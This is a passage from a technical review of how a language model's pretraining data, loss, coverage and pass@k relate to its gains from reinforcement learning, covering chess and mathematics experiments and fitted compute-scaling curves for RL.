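The missing information about Qwen's data makes all these explanations hard to test. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public data. The data combined general mathematical text with up to three collections of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM's solutions are in simple Python code, OpenMathInstruct1's are in a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2's are in ordinary language.

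They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K problems, rewarding only correct answers. Within the first pass through the problems, the models settled on one of the formats from pretraining and almost stopped using the others. Their largest rise in accuracy came at the same time. In one 150M model, the accuracy of the most common answer in 64 attempts also rose by about 5 points, but pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

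A simple calculation shows why training usually favours the most accurate format. Suppose a model uses format f in a share w of its attempts, with accuracy a, and its overall accuracy is ā. In basic reinforcement learning, the average update to the model's preference for f is proportional to

w(a − ā)

so formats with above-average accuracy become more common, and they do so faster if the model already uses them often. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports the same tendency in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the reasoning patterns with the highest success rates became more frequent after reinforcement learning.

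The initial share and accuracy of each format do not always predict which one PPO will favor, though. Pretraining for one of Zhao and colleagues' 150M models included four passes over OpenMathInstruct1. Before PPO, 62% of this model's answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% were in the TinyGSM format, which was more accurate. PPO moved it to the TinyGSM format. Another model, whose pretraining included eight passes, started with a similar mix, and the TinyGSM format was again more accurate, but PPO moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and it ended with a lower score.

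Model size also affected which output format the model settled on. After pretraining on all three collections, the 150M model settled on TinyGSM's code, while the 1B model settled on ordinary language, which had been its least common format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. The 1B model still ended with a higher score.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the 1B models on MATH-500 after the same reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. The three models pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points each, reaching around 44%. The two pretrained without it gained 4 or 5 points, reaching 9.6% and 12.6%. OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems based on the MATH training set, so reinforcement learning on easy problems helped most when pretraining had already included harder ones.

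These models are small, and all three collections derive partly from the GSM8K training problems used for PPO, so pretraining had prepared the models unusually well for the task. But the study, in which every dataset is known, shows that the pretraining mixture can determine both how much a model gains from PPO and how it reasons afterwards.

### What coverage means

Chen and colleagues offer a theory of what a base model needs. Let π(y|x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x under a reference source of good answers, and π̂(y|x) its probability under the model. The coverage profile is

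Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

where the prompt x is random and y is an answer drawn from the reference source. In words, it is the share of good answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability that the reference gives them. Despite its name, the profile measures missing coverage, so a lower value is better.

If each problem has only one acceptable answer, the reference gives that answer a probability of 1, and Cov_N simplifies to the share of problems that the model solves on at most one attempt in N.

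This explains why best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes N attempts and a checker picks the best, needs coverage. If the model succeeds on one attempt in N on average, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct is about 63%. That chance rises to almost 100% if the model's success rate is ten times higher, and falls to about 10% if it is ten times lower. Best-of-N therefore fails mainly on the problems that Cov_N counts. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work.

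The argument for reinforcement learning is less complete. A model with very poor coverage gives GRPO few correct attempts to reward, but Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary" for methods like GRPO. Their results concern a fixed model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model's success rates as it trains. Gandhi and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models started with similar accuracy, and part of the later difference between them may be that Qwen's habits became more useful during training.

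### Equal loss, unequal coverage

Loss and coverage both summarize the same quantity, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π̂(y|x). Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the model's loss on whole answers minus a constant that depends only on the data. Coverage measures how often this logarithm exceeds log N. Two models can have the same average but differ in how often they give a good answer a very low probability.

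Suppose a test has equal numbers of algebra and geometry problems, each with one acceptable solution of 500 tokens. An "even" model has a total loss of 5 nats on every solution. An "uneven" model has a total loss of 0.1 nats on each algebra solution and 9.9 on each geometry solution. Both average 5 nats per solution, or 0.01 per token. If the two models also have equal losses on all other text, their pretraining losses are equal.

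| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt, algebra | 0.67% | 90% |
| Success rate per attempt, geometry | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| Pass@1 on the whole test | 0.67% | 45% |
| Pass@16 | 10% | 50% |
| Pass@1,024 | 99.9% | 52.5% |
| Cov₁₆ (lower is better) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cov₁,₀₂₄ (lower is better) | 0 | 0.5 |

The uneven model does far better with one attempt per problem, but the even model has more to gain from reinforcement learning. Neither average loss nor pass@1 shows this advantage. With 16 attempts per problem, about one group in ten contains a correct solution for the even model to learn from, in both algebra and geometry. For the uneven model, only about one geometry group in 1,250 does. The uneven model would probably improve at algebra and learn no geometry, while the even model could improve at both.

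Loss does place some limit on how bad coverage can be. Chen and colleagues prove that for N of at least e (about 2.72),

Cov_N ≤ D / log(N/e)

where D is the KL divergence on whole answers. In the example, D is 5 nats, because the reference gives each solution a probability of 1. To guarantee from this formula that Cov_N is at most 10%, one would need N to be about 10²². The even model in fact reaches a pass rate of 90% with about 340 attempts. The guarantee is so weak because it must also cover the worst way of distributing the same loss.

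The formula is weaker still for longer answers, because the number of attempts it requires grows exponentially with the KL divergence on a whole answer, which generally grows with the answer's length. In Chen and colleagues' graph-reasoning experiments, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage did not get worse.

### What next-token training guarantees

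Next-token training can still improve coverage even when the loss is a poor measure of it. Chen and colleagues' main theorem is that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy as training data grows. Their guarantee for coverage does not get worse with longer answers, unlike their guarantees for cross-entropy, and coverage improves faster for larger N.

A few extreme failures can make a model's loss very large even when most good answers keep a reasonable probability. Suppose a coin has a one in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and a model learns from 100 tosses. About 90% of the time, all 100 are tails, and the model that best fits them gives heads a probability of zero. Its expected loss on new tosses is then infinite, because heads can still occur. But its coverage fails only on heads, which is one toss in 1,000 on average.

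The theorem assumes that some model in the class can match the data distribution exactly and that training finds the model that best fits the data. Chen and colleagues also analyze stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that developers actually use, in a simplified model whose internal features are fixed. There, ordinary stochastic gradient descent improves coverage but does worse on longer sequences, and rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length.

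The training data must also contain good answers to the task. If the source of the data would answer a problem correctly 10% of the time, and the model fails to cover a share ε of the source's answers at level N/10, the error of best-of-N is roughly 10ε. Next-token training can therefore give the model the coverage present in its corpus, but the theorem gives no guarantee about abilities that the corpus lacks. This fits the mid-training experiments, in which adding text with the right kind of reasoning changed what reinforcement learning could achieve.

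Developers usually cannot measure the coverage profile directly because they do not know the true probability of each text in the corpus, except in distillation when the teacher's probabilities are available. To choose between checkpoints, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares models with one another. In their experiments, this method yielded better models for repeated sampling than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. For problems with checkable answers, measuring pass@k is simpler.

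### Measurements that predict the result

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested pass@k as a predictor in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They made many versions of a model with different supervised fine-tuning, applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to each, and checked which earlier measurement best predicted the final score. The experiments took more than a million GPU-hours. They reported correlations for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

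A model's score after fine-tuning was often a misleading guide to its score after reinforcement learning. Models trained on the same examples eight times scored higher after fine-tuning than models trained on them twice, but lower after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly at first, probably because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote. After reinforcement learning, those models did worse than models trained on solutions of varied length.

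Kang and colleagues compared this score with pass@64 and with the fine-tuned model's loss on reasoning examples held out from its training data. The table shows each measurement's rank correlation with the final score, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Model and what varied in fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, number of examples and repetitions | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
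| Mistral, number of examples and repetitions | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral, choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss and pass@64 ranked models about equally well when only the number of examples and repetitions varied, but held-out loss could be better at predicting the final score itself. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the fine-tuned models and used it to predict the scores of the rest. For Mistral, held-out loss accounted for 79% of the variation in the final score, compared with 57% for pass@64 and 29% for pass@1.

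One of the two better predictors is therefore itself a loss. Pretraining loss averages over every sort of text before fine-tuning, whereas this loss is measured after fine-tuning and only on worked solutions of the relevant kind. It also detects damage that pass@1 misses. A model trained repeatedly on the same examples can become more accurate on single attempts while giving other good solutions very low probabilities. The loss rises sharply for those solutions because it uses the logarithm of their probability, and pass@64 falls if the model needs them.

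Held-out loss is useful for comparing models only when it is measured on the same text for each. When Kang and colleagues varied the fine-tuning examples, each dataset had its own validation set, so a low loss might only have meant that the text was easier to predict. The last two rows of the table therefore have no figures for it. Pass@64 does not have this problem, but it requires at least 64 attempts at every problem, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long. It also uses test problems like those that determine the final score, which gives it an advantage over a loss measured on separate examples.

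The results for Qwen3-4B-Base were different. Fine-tuning greatly improved its score, but the score after reinforcement learning stayed about the same or fell. Kang and colleagues left this model out of their correlations, so the high figures describe only two models, both of which benefited from fine-tuning. The correlations also compare versions of the same model, so they do not show that either measurement would have ranked Qwen2.5-3B above Llama-3.2-3B before either model was trained on Countdown.

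## Running reinforcement learning from checkpoints of known loss

Kang and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of the same model, so they did not test whether pretraining loss predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues tested this directly on chess, which small models can learn to play and where a program can check every move. Their models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning. This is the strongest evidence that loss predicts the outcome, although the models differed only in size and amount of training data.

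### From human games to chess puzzles

Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on chess games that people had played on Lichess. The models read each game as a list of moves, with four tokens per move, and learned to predict the next token. The team measured pretraining loss on other games.

The models then learned to solve chess puzzles, which require finding the best move in a position and again after each reply by the opponent. To prepare examples for supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters proposed several ways the game might continue, and a chess engine picked the best one. Every model trained on the same examples, which taught it to write out possible lines of play before choosing one. In the reinforcement learning stage, which used GRPO, the models made eight attempts at each puzzle, and an attempt earned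 a reward only if every move matched the solution.

Because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, their main experiment applied it to only four of the ten sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from base models with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. To check the results, they also ran it on four models of two other sizes, 32 and 410 million parameters. They compared the compute used in the two stages by counting arithmetic operations. Pretraining takes the usual six per parameter per token, and reinforcement learning takes about ten: two to write the attempt, two for a reference copy of the model to score it, and six to train on it.

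### A law with a level and a rate

The 36 runs fit a simple law for the score after reinforcement learning:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where

- R is the share of puzzles the model solves with one attempt each;
- L is the base model's pretraining loss;
- N is its number of parameters, and T the number of tokens in its pretraining;
- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning;
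- C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute, which they set at 10²⁰ operations;
- f(L) is the predicted score when C equals C_ref;
- g(N, T) is the gain in score for each tenfold increase in C.

Pretraining loss therefore determines the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning, while the amount of pretraining data and the size of the model determine how fast the score rises with further reinforcement learning.

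In an invented example, a base model has an f(L) of 0.30 and a g of 0.05. Ten times the reference compute raises its score to 0.35, and a hundred times raises it to 0.40. A second base model has a lower loss, and so an f(L) of 0.35. With the same g, it needs only ten times the reference compute to reach 0.40. With a g of 0.06, it needs about seven times the reference compute.

The fitted curve for the level is

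f(L) = 0.031 + 130 · exp(−12.85 · L)

so lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 nats raises the predicted score from 24% to 43%. (Chess losses are much lower than losses on ordinary text, partly because the vocabulary has only 81 tokens.) For the rate, Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line in the logarithms of T and N. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added between 1.6 and 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ten times as many parameters added between 0.4 and 1.4 points. The ranges come from refitting the law with one model size left out each time.

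### How closely loss predicted the scores

Across the 36 runs, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the fitted score was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at 10²⁰. The correlation between the number of pretraining tokens and the rate of improvement was 0.84. Loss accounted for 70% of the variation in the models' scores after supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with 98% of the variation in the fitted scores at 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning.

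The correlation of −0.99 probably overstates how well loss predicts measured scores, because the smaller models never used as much as 10²⁰ operations of compute. Each step covered 256 puzzles with eight attempts each, and no run lasted more than 5,000 steps. Even with answers of the maximum length, that comes to less than 10¹⁹ operations for a 20M model, so its score at 10²⁰ is extrapolated from the line fitted to its run. Extending the lines also gives more weight to their slopes, which are themselves related to pretraining, and this may be part of why the correlation strengthens from −0.93 to −0.99.

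Predictions for runs left out of the fit are better evidence. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law without one run and supplied that run's measured loss, the typical error along its whole curve was 1.0 percentage point. When they also predicted the loss, from the model's size and number of tokens, the error was 1.9 points. For the four extra runs at 32M and 410M parameters, which were never in the fit, it was 2.3 points. They also left out all runs of one size at a time. The error was between 1.3 and 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680M models, the only case that required predicting a size larger than any in the fit. The 4.8-point error is the most relevant to forecasters, who usually want to predict a larger model.

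The rate is harder to interpret than the level. Scores in reinforcement learning tend to follow an S-shaped curve, and a straight line can describe only the middle. The slope is lower near the bottom, where a run has barely begun to improve, and near the top, where little room for improvement remains. Base models with more pretraining may therefore have shown steeper gains partly because their runs had moved past the slow start. The law is based on puzzles of intermediate difficulty to keep the models away from both ends of the curve. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models were already close to their limit and gained little.

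This may also explain an apparent conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who built word problems from graphs of simple calculations. In their experiments, reinforcement learning added less as pretraining covered more of the harder problems. It helped most when pretraining had included only a few of them, raising pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. More pretraining can thus speed up improvement from reinforcement learning while a task is still hard for the model, but leave little to gain once the task has become easy.

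### More than one attempt

The law predicts single-attempt scores. With 16 attempts per puzzle (pass@16), reinforcement learning helped the 20M models at first, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. For those larger models, using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve.

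In chess, researchers can also measure how training changes the probability of each legal move. For one 50M model, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 chains of reasoning per puzzle and averaged the move probabilities that followed them. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the most likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three, which helps explain why pass@16 barely rose.

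They describe the correct moves that rose from below 5% as "nearly absent" before reinforcement learning, which is a stronger claim than the threshold supports. A move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time, so repeated sampling could have found many such moves. Still, reinforcement learning did more than sharpen the model's preferences uniformly. Uniform sharpening would raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale the results, but the best such power removed only 17% of the difference between the fine-tuned model and the model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning.

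### A check in mathematics

To see whether the pattern holds for ordinary language, Shen and colleagues pretrained one model with about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and trained each for another 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. Completing the learning-rate schedule for each checkpoint made them easier to compare. They then gave every checkpoint the same supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

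On 500 new problems, checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster. The relation between loss and score also became closer with more reinforcement learning compute.

This check is weaker than the chess experiment because all 14 checkpoints come from one run of one model. Loss falls as the number of tokens rises, so ordering the checkpoints by loss or by tokens gives almost the same result, as would ordering them by anything else that improves steadily during pretraining. The experiment therefore cannot show that loss predicts the level while tokens predict the rate. The chess experiment offered some way to separate loss from tokens, because models of different sizes could reach similar losses with different amounts of data.

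### What the experiments held fixed

The chess models shared one corpus, one architecture and one set of training choices, and differed only in size and length of pretraining. Under these conditions, loss was also a good guide to scores after supervised fine-tuning. It was a poor guide in the experiments by Han and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, who compared recipes at a fixed size. The chess experiment extends the first finding to reinforcement learning, but it does not test whether loss is a poor guide there too when recipes differ and size is fixed.

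Every chess model used the same kind of learning rate decay, so the effect of that choice is untested. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that lowering the learning rate during pretraining improves pretraining measurements but makes a model less adaptable in supervised fine-tuning. The law's constants would already include any such effect in the chess models. A developer who dropped the decay might get a base model with a higher loss and a better final score, which the law could not predict.

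The chess corpus also avoids much of the averaging that makes pretraining loss hard to interpret. Every token in it describes a chess game, so a lower average loss usually means better predictions of chess moves. The mathematics experiment partly shared this advantage.

For general models, loss on selected text may predict performance after post-training better than average loss does. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) measures how well base models predict the decisive actions in records of coding agents at work, using bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. Across ten base models from several developers, refining the measure raised its rank correlation with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, from 0.915 to 0.964. The developers used different corpora and different post-training, so this is evidence across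 training recipes, which chess cannot provide. But the final scores ranged from 39% to 81%, and models that far apart are much easier to rank than two versions of similar quality.

### Reinforcement learning after four billion tokens

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how early reinforcement learning begins to work during pretraining. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. They trained copies of each checkpoint with GRPO alone, with supervised fine-tuning alone, or with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. They compared checkpoints by number of training tokens, not by loss, so their results concern the timing of reinforcement learning more than the law.

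GRPO raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18% on a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the usual compute-optimal amount for a model of this size. The base model had eight worked examples in its prompt and the trained model had none, so a lack of examples does not explain the base model's low score.

The model did not need to be good at arithmetic for GRPO to begin, because each group contained 32 attempts. If the model succeeded on 2% of attempts at every training question, 48% of groups would include at least one correct answer. The true share was probably lower, because success rates differ between questions and the model had no examples to follow during training.

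Reinforcement learning from the early checkpoints was unreliable, however. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed while others that differed only in random seed succeeded. At 4 billion tokens, the reward on training questions rose almost identically in a successful run and a failed one, but on new questions the failed run earned a reward of only 10%, all of it for using the right format. Its single-attempt score on GSM8K barely rose, and its pass@32 fell. Bansal and colleagues report the favourable seeds for these checkpoints, so 18% is what reinforcement learning could achieve at that stage, and a single run may do worse.

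The failures had stopped by 10 billion tokens. GRPO alone then matched fine-tuning followed by GRPO on GSM8K, and scored higher on single attempts than fine-tuning with one solution per question. However, fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per question gave better results than GRPO with 8 or 32 attempts. A model can therefore gain something from many different correct solutions that it does not gain from its own attempts.

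### More mathematics or a larger model

Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on the harder problems in MATH. It improved the base model but did worse than fine-tuning followed by GRPO throughout pretraining. To try to remedy this, Bansal and colleagues pretrained two new models from scratch. One had 4 billion parameters and was trained on the original 50 billion tokens. The other kept the original size but was trained on an additional 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning.

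The larger model scored higher on MATH both before and after GRPO, but it gained no more from GRPO than the original model did. The extra mathematics text produced a substantially larger gain and brought direct GRPO up to the level of supervised fine-tuning. It added about 20% to the compute of the original pretraining run, compared with about 300% for the larger model.

The larger model's result is roughly what the chess law predicts. More parameters lower the loss and so raise the score, but they only weakly affect its rate of improvement. The law does not account for the effect of the extra mathematics. Going from 50 to 60 billion tokens adds only 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, which in chess would add about 0.1 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The content of the added text must have mattered far more than its quantity, which is all that T measures.

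Giving the model more attempts per question during reinforcement learning did not make up for weaker preparation beforehand. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 and 64 attempts per question on questions that the model usually failed. With 64 attempts, the model learned more from each question, but it ended at about the same score and used far more compute.

Experiments on a larger model also show that token counts do not carry over from one corpus to another. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied 500 steps of reinforcement learning to checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the average gain was 0.4 points. After 3,896 billion it was 79.5 points, from a starting accuracy of 2.5%. The earlier checkpoint had seen about five tokens per parameter, slightly more than the checkpoint that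 reached 18% on GSM8K, but its corpus was mostly web text. (The tests and the length of reinforcement learning also differed, so the corpus may not explain the whole difference.)

Mao and colleagues found that a checkpoint's starting score could fail to predict its score after reinforcement learning. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% of problems solved reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Loss might have distinguished the two, since it keeps falling while a score stays near zero, but it would not have shown when each skill became trainable. At 462 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 97.5% on a task of looking up invented facts but to only 8.5% on arithmetic. A single average loss can give a different forecast for each task only if someone has first fitted a separate curve for each.

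For a particular task, pass@k is a more practical test. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k on GSM8K and MATH before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. The pattern included the 4B model and the one with extra mathematics. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that control robots. Among checkpoints with similar pass@1, pass@k at large k predicted the result of reinforcement learning better than pass@1 did.

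### Expansion without fine-tuning

Bansal and colleagues also found that GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly to a base checkpoint. When they applied it after supervised fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the fine-tuning stage, not reinforcement learning itself, causes the sharpening that other researchers observed.

The chess results fit this pattern, since every chess model had supervised fine-tuning first and pass@16 then barely rose in the larger ones. But the conclusion is too strong, because fine-tuning may have made the improvement that GRPO would otherwise have made. Fine-tuning raised pass@32 a great deal before GRPO began, and from about 10 billion tokens both routes ended at similar levels.

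Thirty-two attempts are also too few to settle whether the model can solve new problems. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, some base models needed more than a hundred attempts to overtake the trained ones, and those models had no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning either. If a weak checkpoint solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 28% chance of solving it within 32 attempts and a 92% chance within 256. If reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 10%, the gain would look like expansion at 32 attempts and mostly like sharpening at 256.

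Skipping supervised fine-tuning had a clearer advantage outside mathematics. Across six such benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while GRPO alone left it almost unchanged.

### When to stop pretraining

The two studies seem to disagree about when reinforcement learning should begin because they addressed different questions. Bansal and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could improve an early checkpoint, and they argue for using it much earlier than developers do now. Shen and colleagues tested whether it was the best use of a limited budget, and they found that starting from a weakly pretrained model gave poor returns.

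The settings for the GSM8K experiments list ten passes over about 80,000 questions, with 32 attempts at each question per pass, or about 26 million attempts. If a question and its answer take 200 tokens in total, and each token requires ten operations per parameter, the reinforcement learning used roughly twice as much compute as the 4 billion tokens of pretraining before it. The same compute could have extended pretraining to about 12 billion tokens, past the stage where some seeds failed.

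In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget. For the 20M models, it rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. The fitted law gives a similar pattern across model sizes, with a share of about 20% when the 50M model becomes the best choice and 28% when the 680M model does. These shares can change slightly with little effect on the predicted score. They are best for single attempts, and a developer who wanted the highest pass@16 would often do better to keep pretraining.

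## Predicting gains from the compute spent on reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues had to train dozens of base models to learn how pretraining affects reinforcement learning in chess. A developer usually has one base model and wants to predict, from the gains so far, how much doubling the reinforcement learning compute would add to its score. Several groups have fitted smooth curves that predict this fairly well in mathematics. The curves are less reliable for predicting where the improvement will stop, and unlike the chess law, they do not include the base model's pretraining loss.

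### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to study this problem. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on examples of worked reasoning. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on Polaris-53K, a collection of mathematics problems, holding out 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and the share of correct attempts, or pass rate, gave one point on the curve.

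The points followed the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where

- R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ the pass rate at the start;
- A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the run approaches as compute grows;
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain;
- B is the steepness of the rise around the midpoint.

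Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips and a much smaller model. They fitted the curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, which gave A = 0.645, C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70. The share of the total gain after C hours is then 1/(1 + (10,909/C)^1.70). At 5,000 hours, (10,909/5,000)^1.70 is 3.77, so the share is 1/4.77, or 21%. It reaches 80% at 25,000 hours, 93% at 50,000 and 98% at 100,000.

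The second half of the run stayed close to the extrapolated curve. This test used the most compute in the study, but it was easy because the curve had almost levelled off by 50,000 hours. Going from 93% to 98% of the gain can add at most 3 points to the pass rate, whatever the starting pass rate. The other extrapolations also began late, as the last two columns of the table show. The shares in the table are calculated from the fitted constants, with the GPU-hours in brackets.

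| Run | A | C_mid | B | Share of gain when the fit ended | Share when the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, batch of 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 90% (8,000) | 97% (16,000) |
| 8B model, batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 93% (50,000) | 98% (100,000) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 90% (16,000) | 98% (45,000) |

The predicted asymptote also depended heavily on the choice of formula. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law to the same data from the longest run, it gave an asymptote of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem on every attempt. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours instead, the asymptote fell to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right asymptote only when fitted to late data,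 such as from 30,000 to 60,000 hours, where the two formulas are nearly the same.

### What changes the asymptote

Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe much like GRPO and changed one choice at a time. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the asymptote, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the added precision reduces this mismatch. Replacing the clipped objective with one called CISPO also raised A by a large margin. CISPO limits the weight of tokens that clipping can exclude from training, so the model keeps learning from them.

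Longer answers and larger batches raised the asymptote, A, but slowed early progress. Increasing the length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 raised A from 0.610 to 0.645 and moved the midpoint from 2,542 hours to 11,272. A developer who compared the two settings after 3,000 hours would probably choose the shorter limit, even though its asymptote is lower.

Other choices, including how the recipe averages the loss over tokens and normalises advantages, mainly affected speed. The paper is inconsistent about the off-policy algorithm, which governs how far training may run ahead of the copy of the model that writes the attempts. Khatri and colleagues list it in the abstract among the choices that mostly affect speed, but report in an appendix that it also shifts the asymptote. They treat differences in asymptote within 0.02 as noise, because the asymptotes of three identical runs varied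 by up to 0.015.

They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Every version now had about the same asymptote, though going back to the clipped objective lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. Removing the extra precision made little difference to the 8B model but still hurt the larger Scout model. Whether a choice changes the asymptote therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

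The asymptote of one 8B model was 0.52 under an early recipe, 0.61 under ScaleRL and 0.645 with a larger batch. An asymptote therefore depends on the recipe as well as the base model, and is only a lower limit on the base model's ceiling.

Model size had the largest effect. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, outperformed the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its asymptote was 0.710. But the two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, and it provides even less evidence about pretraining loss.

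### A power law across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied size more systematically. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, both base and instruction-tuned, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems and testing on 500 others. Their "test loss" is the share of problems the model gets wrong, which has nothing to do with pretraining loss. They found that

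log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

where L is this error rate, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning, N the number of parameters, and E(N) a constant for each size. The slope k(N) measures how efficiently a model learns. With an invented k of 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the error rate by 10^−0.1, or 0.79, so an error rate of 60% falls to 48%. With a k of 0.05, it falls only to 53%.

Larger models learned more efficiently, but with diminishing returns:

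k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters reaches half of the maximum efficiency K_max, a model with 3N₀ reaches 75%, and a model with 9N₀ reaches 90%. In the Qwen2.5 models, the benefit of size shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32B model did better than the 72B model for the same total compute, because each of its steps takes less compute and it can therefore take more of them.

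Tan and colleagues fitted the law to the models up to 32B and accurately predicted the efficiency of the 72B model. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They conclude that the optimisation process, rather than properties of the base model, governs how performance scales. The evidence supports this only for the shape of the curve. The largest Llama model peaked at about 50% correct and the largest Qwen model, which is similar in size, at about 59%, so the choice of base model still made a difference of about nine points.

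The amount of training mattered more than the number of different problems. When the total amount of training was held constant, models could train on each problem up to 25 times without performing significantly worse, but they began to overfit at 100 times.

Under this law, the error rate keeps falling towards zero as compute grows, so accuracy has no asymptote below 100%. In ScaleRL, the 8B model levelled off at 0.645. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Tan and colleagues' best model still got about 41% of the problems wrong, and a run that is still improving can fit either formula.

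### Why a rising curve does not reveal its ceiling

Many developers describe progress as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. (This is also the starting point for Toby Ord's argument about the cost of gains from reinforcement learning.) A log-linear rise is what the middle of a sigmoid looks like. Let u = B · ln(C/C_mid). The share of the gain made so far is then 1/(1 + e^−u), which is close to 1/2 + u/4 when u is small, so

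R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) · [1/2 + (B/4) · ln(C/C_mid)]

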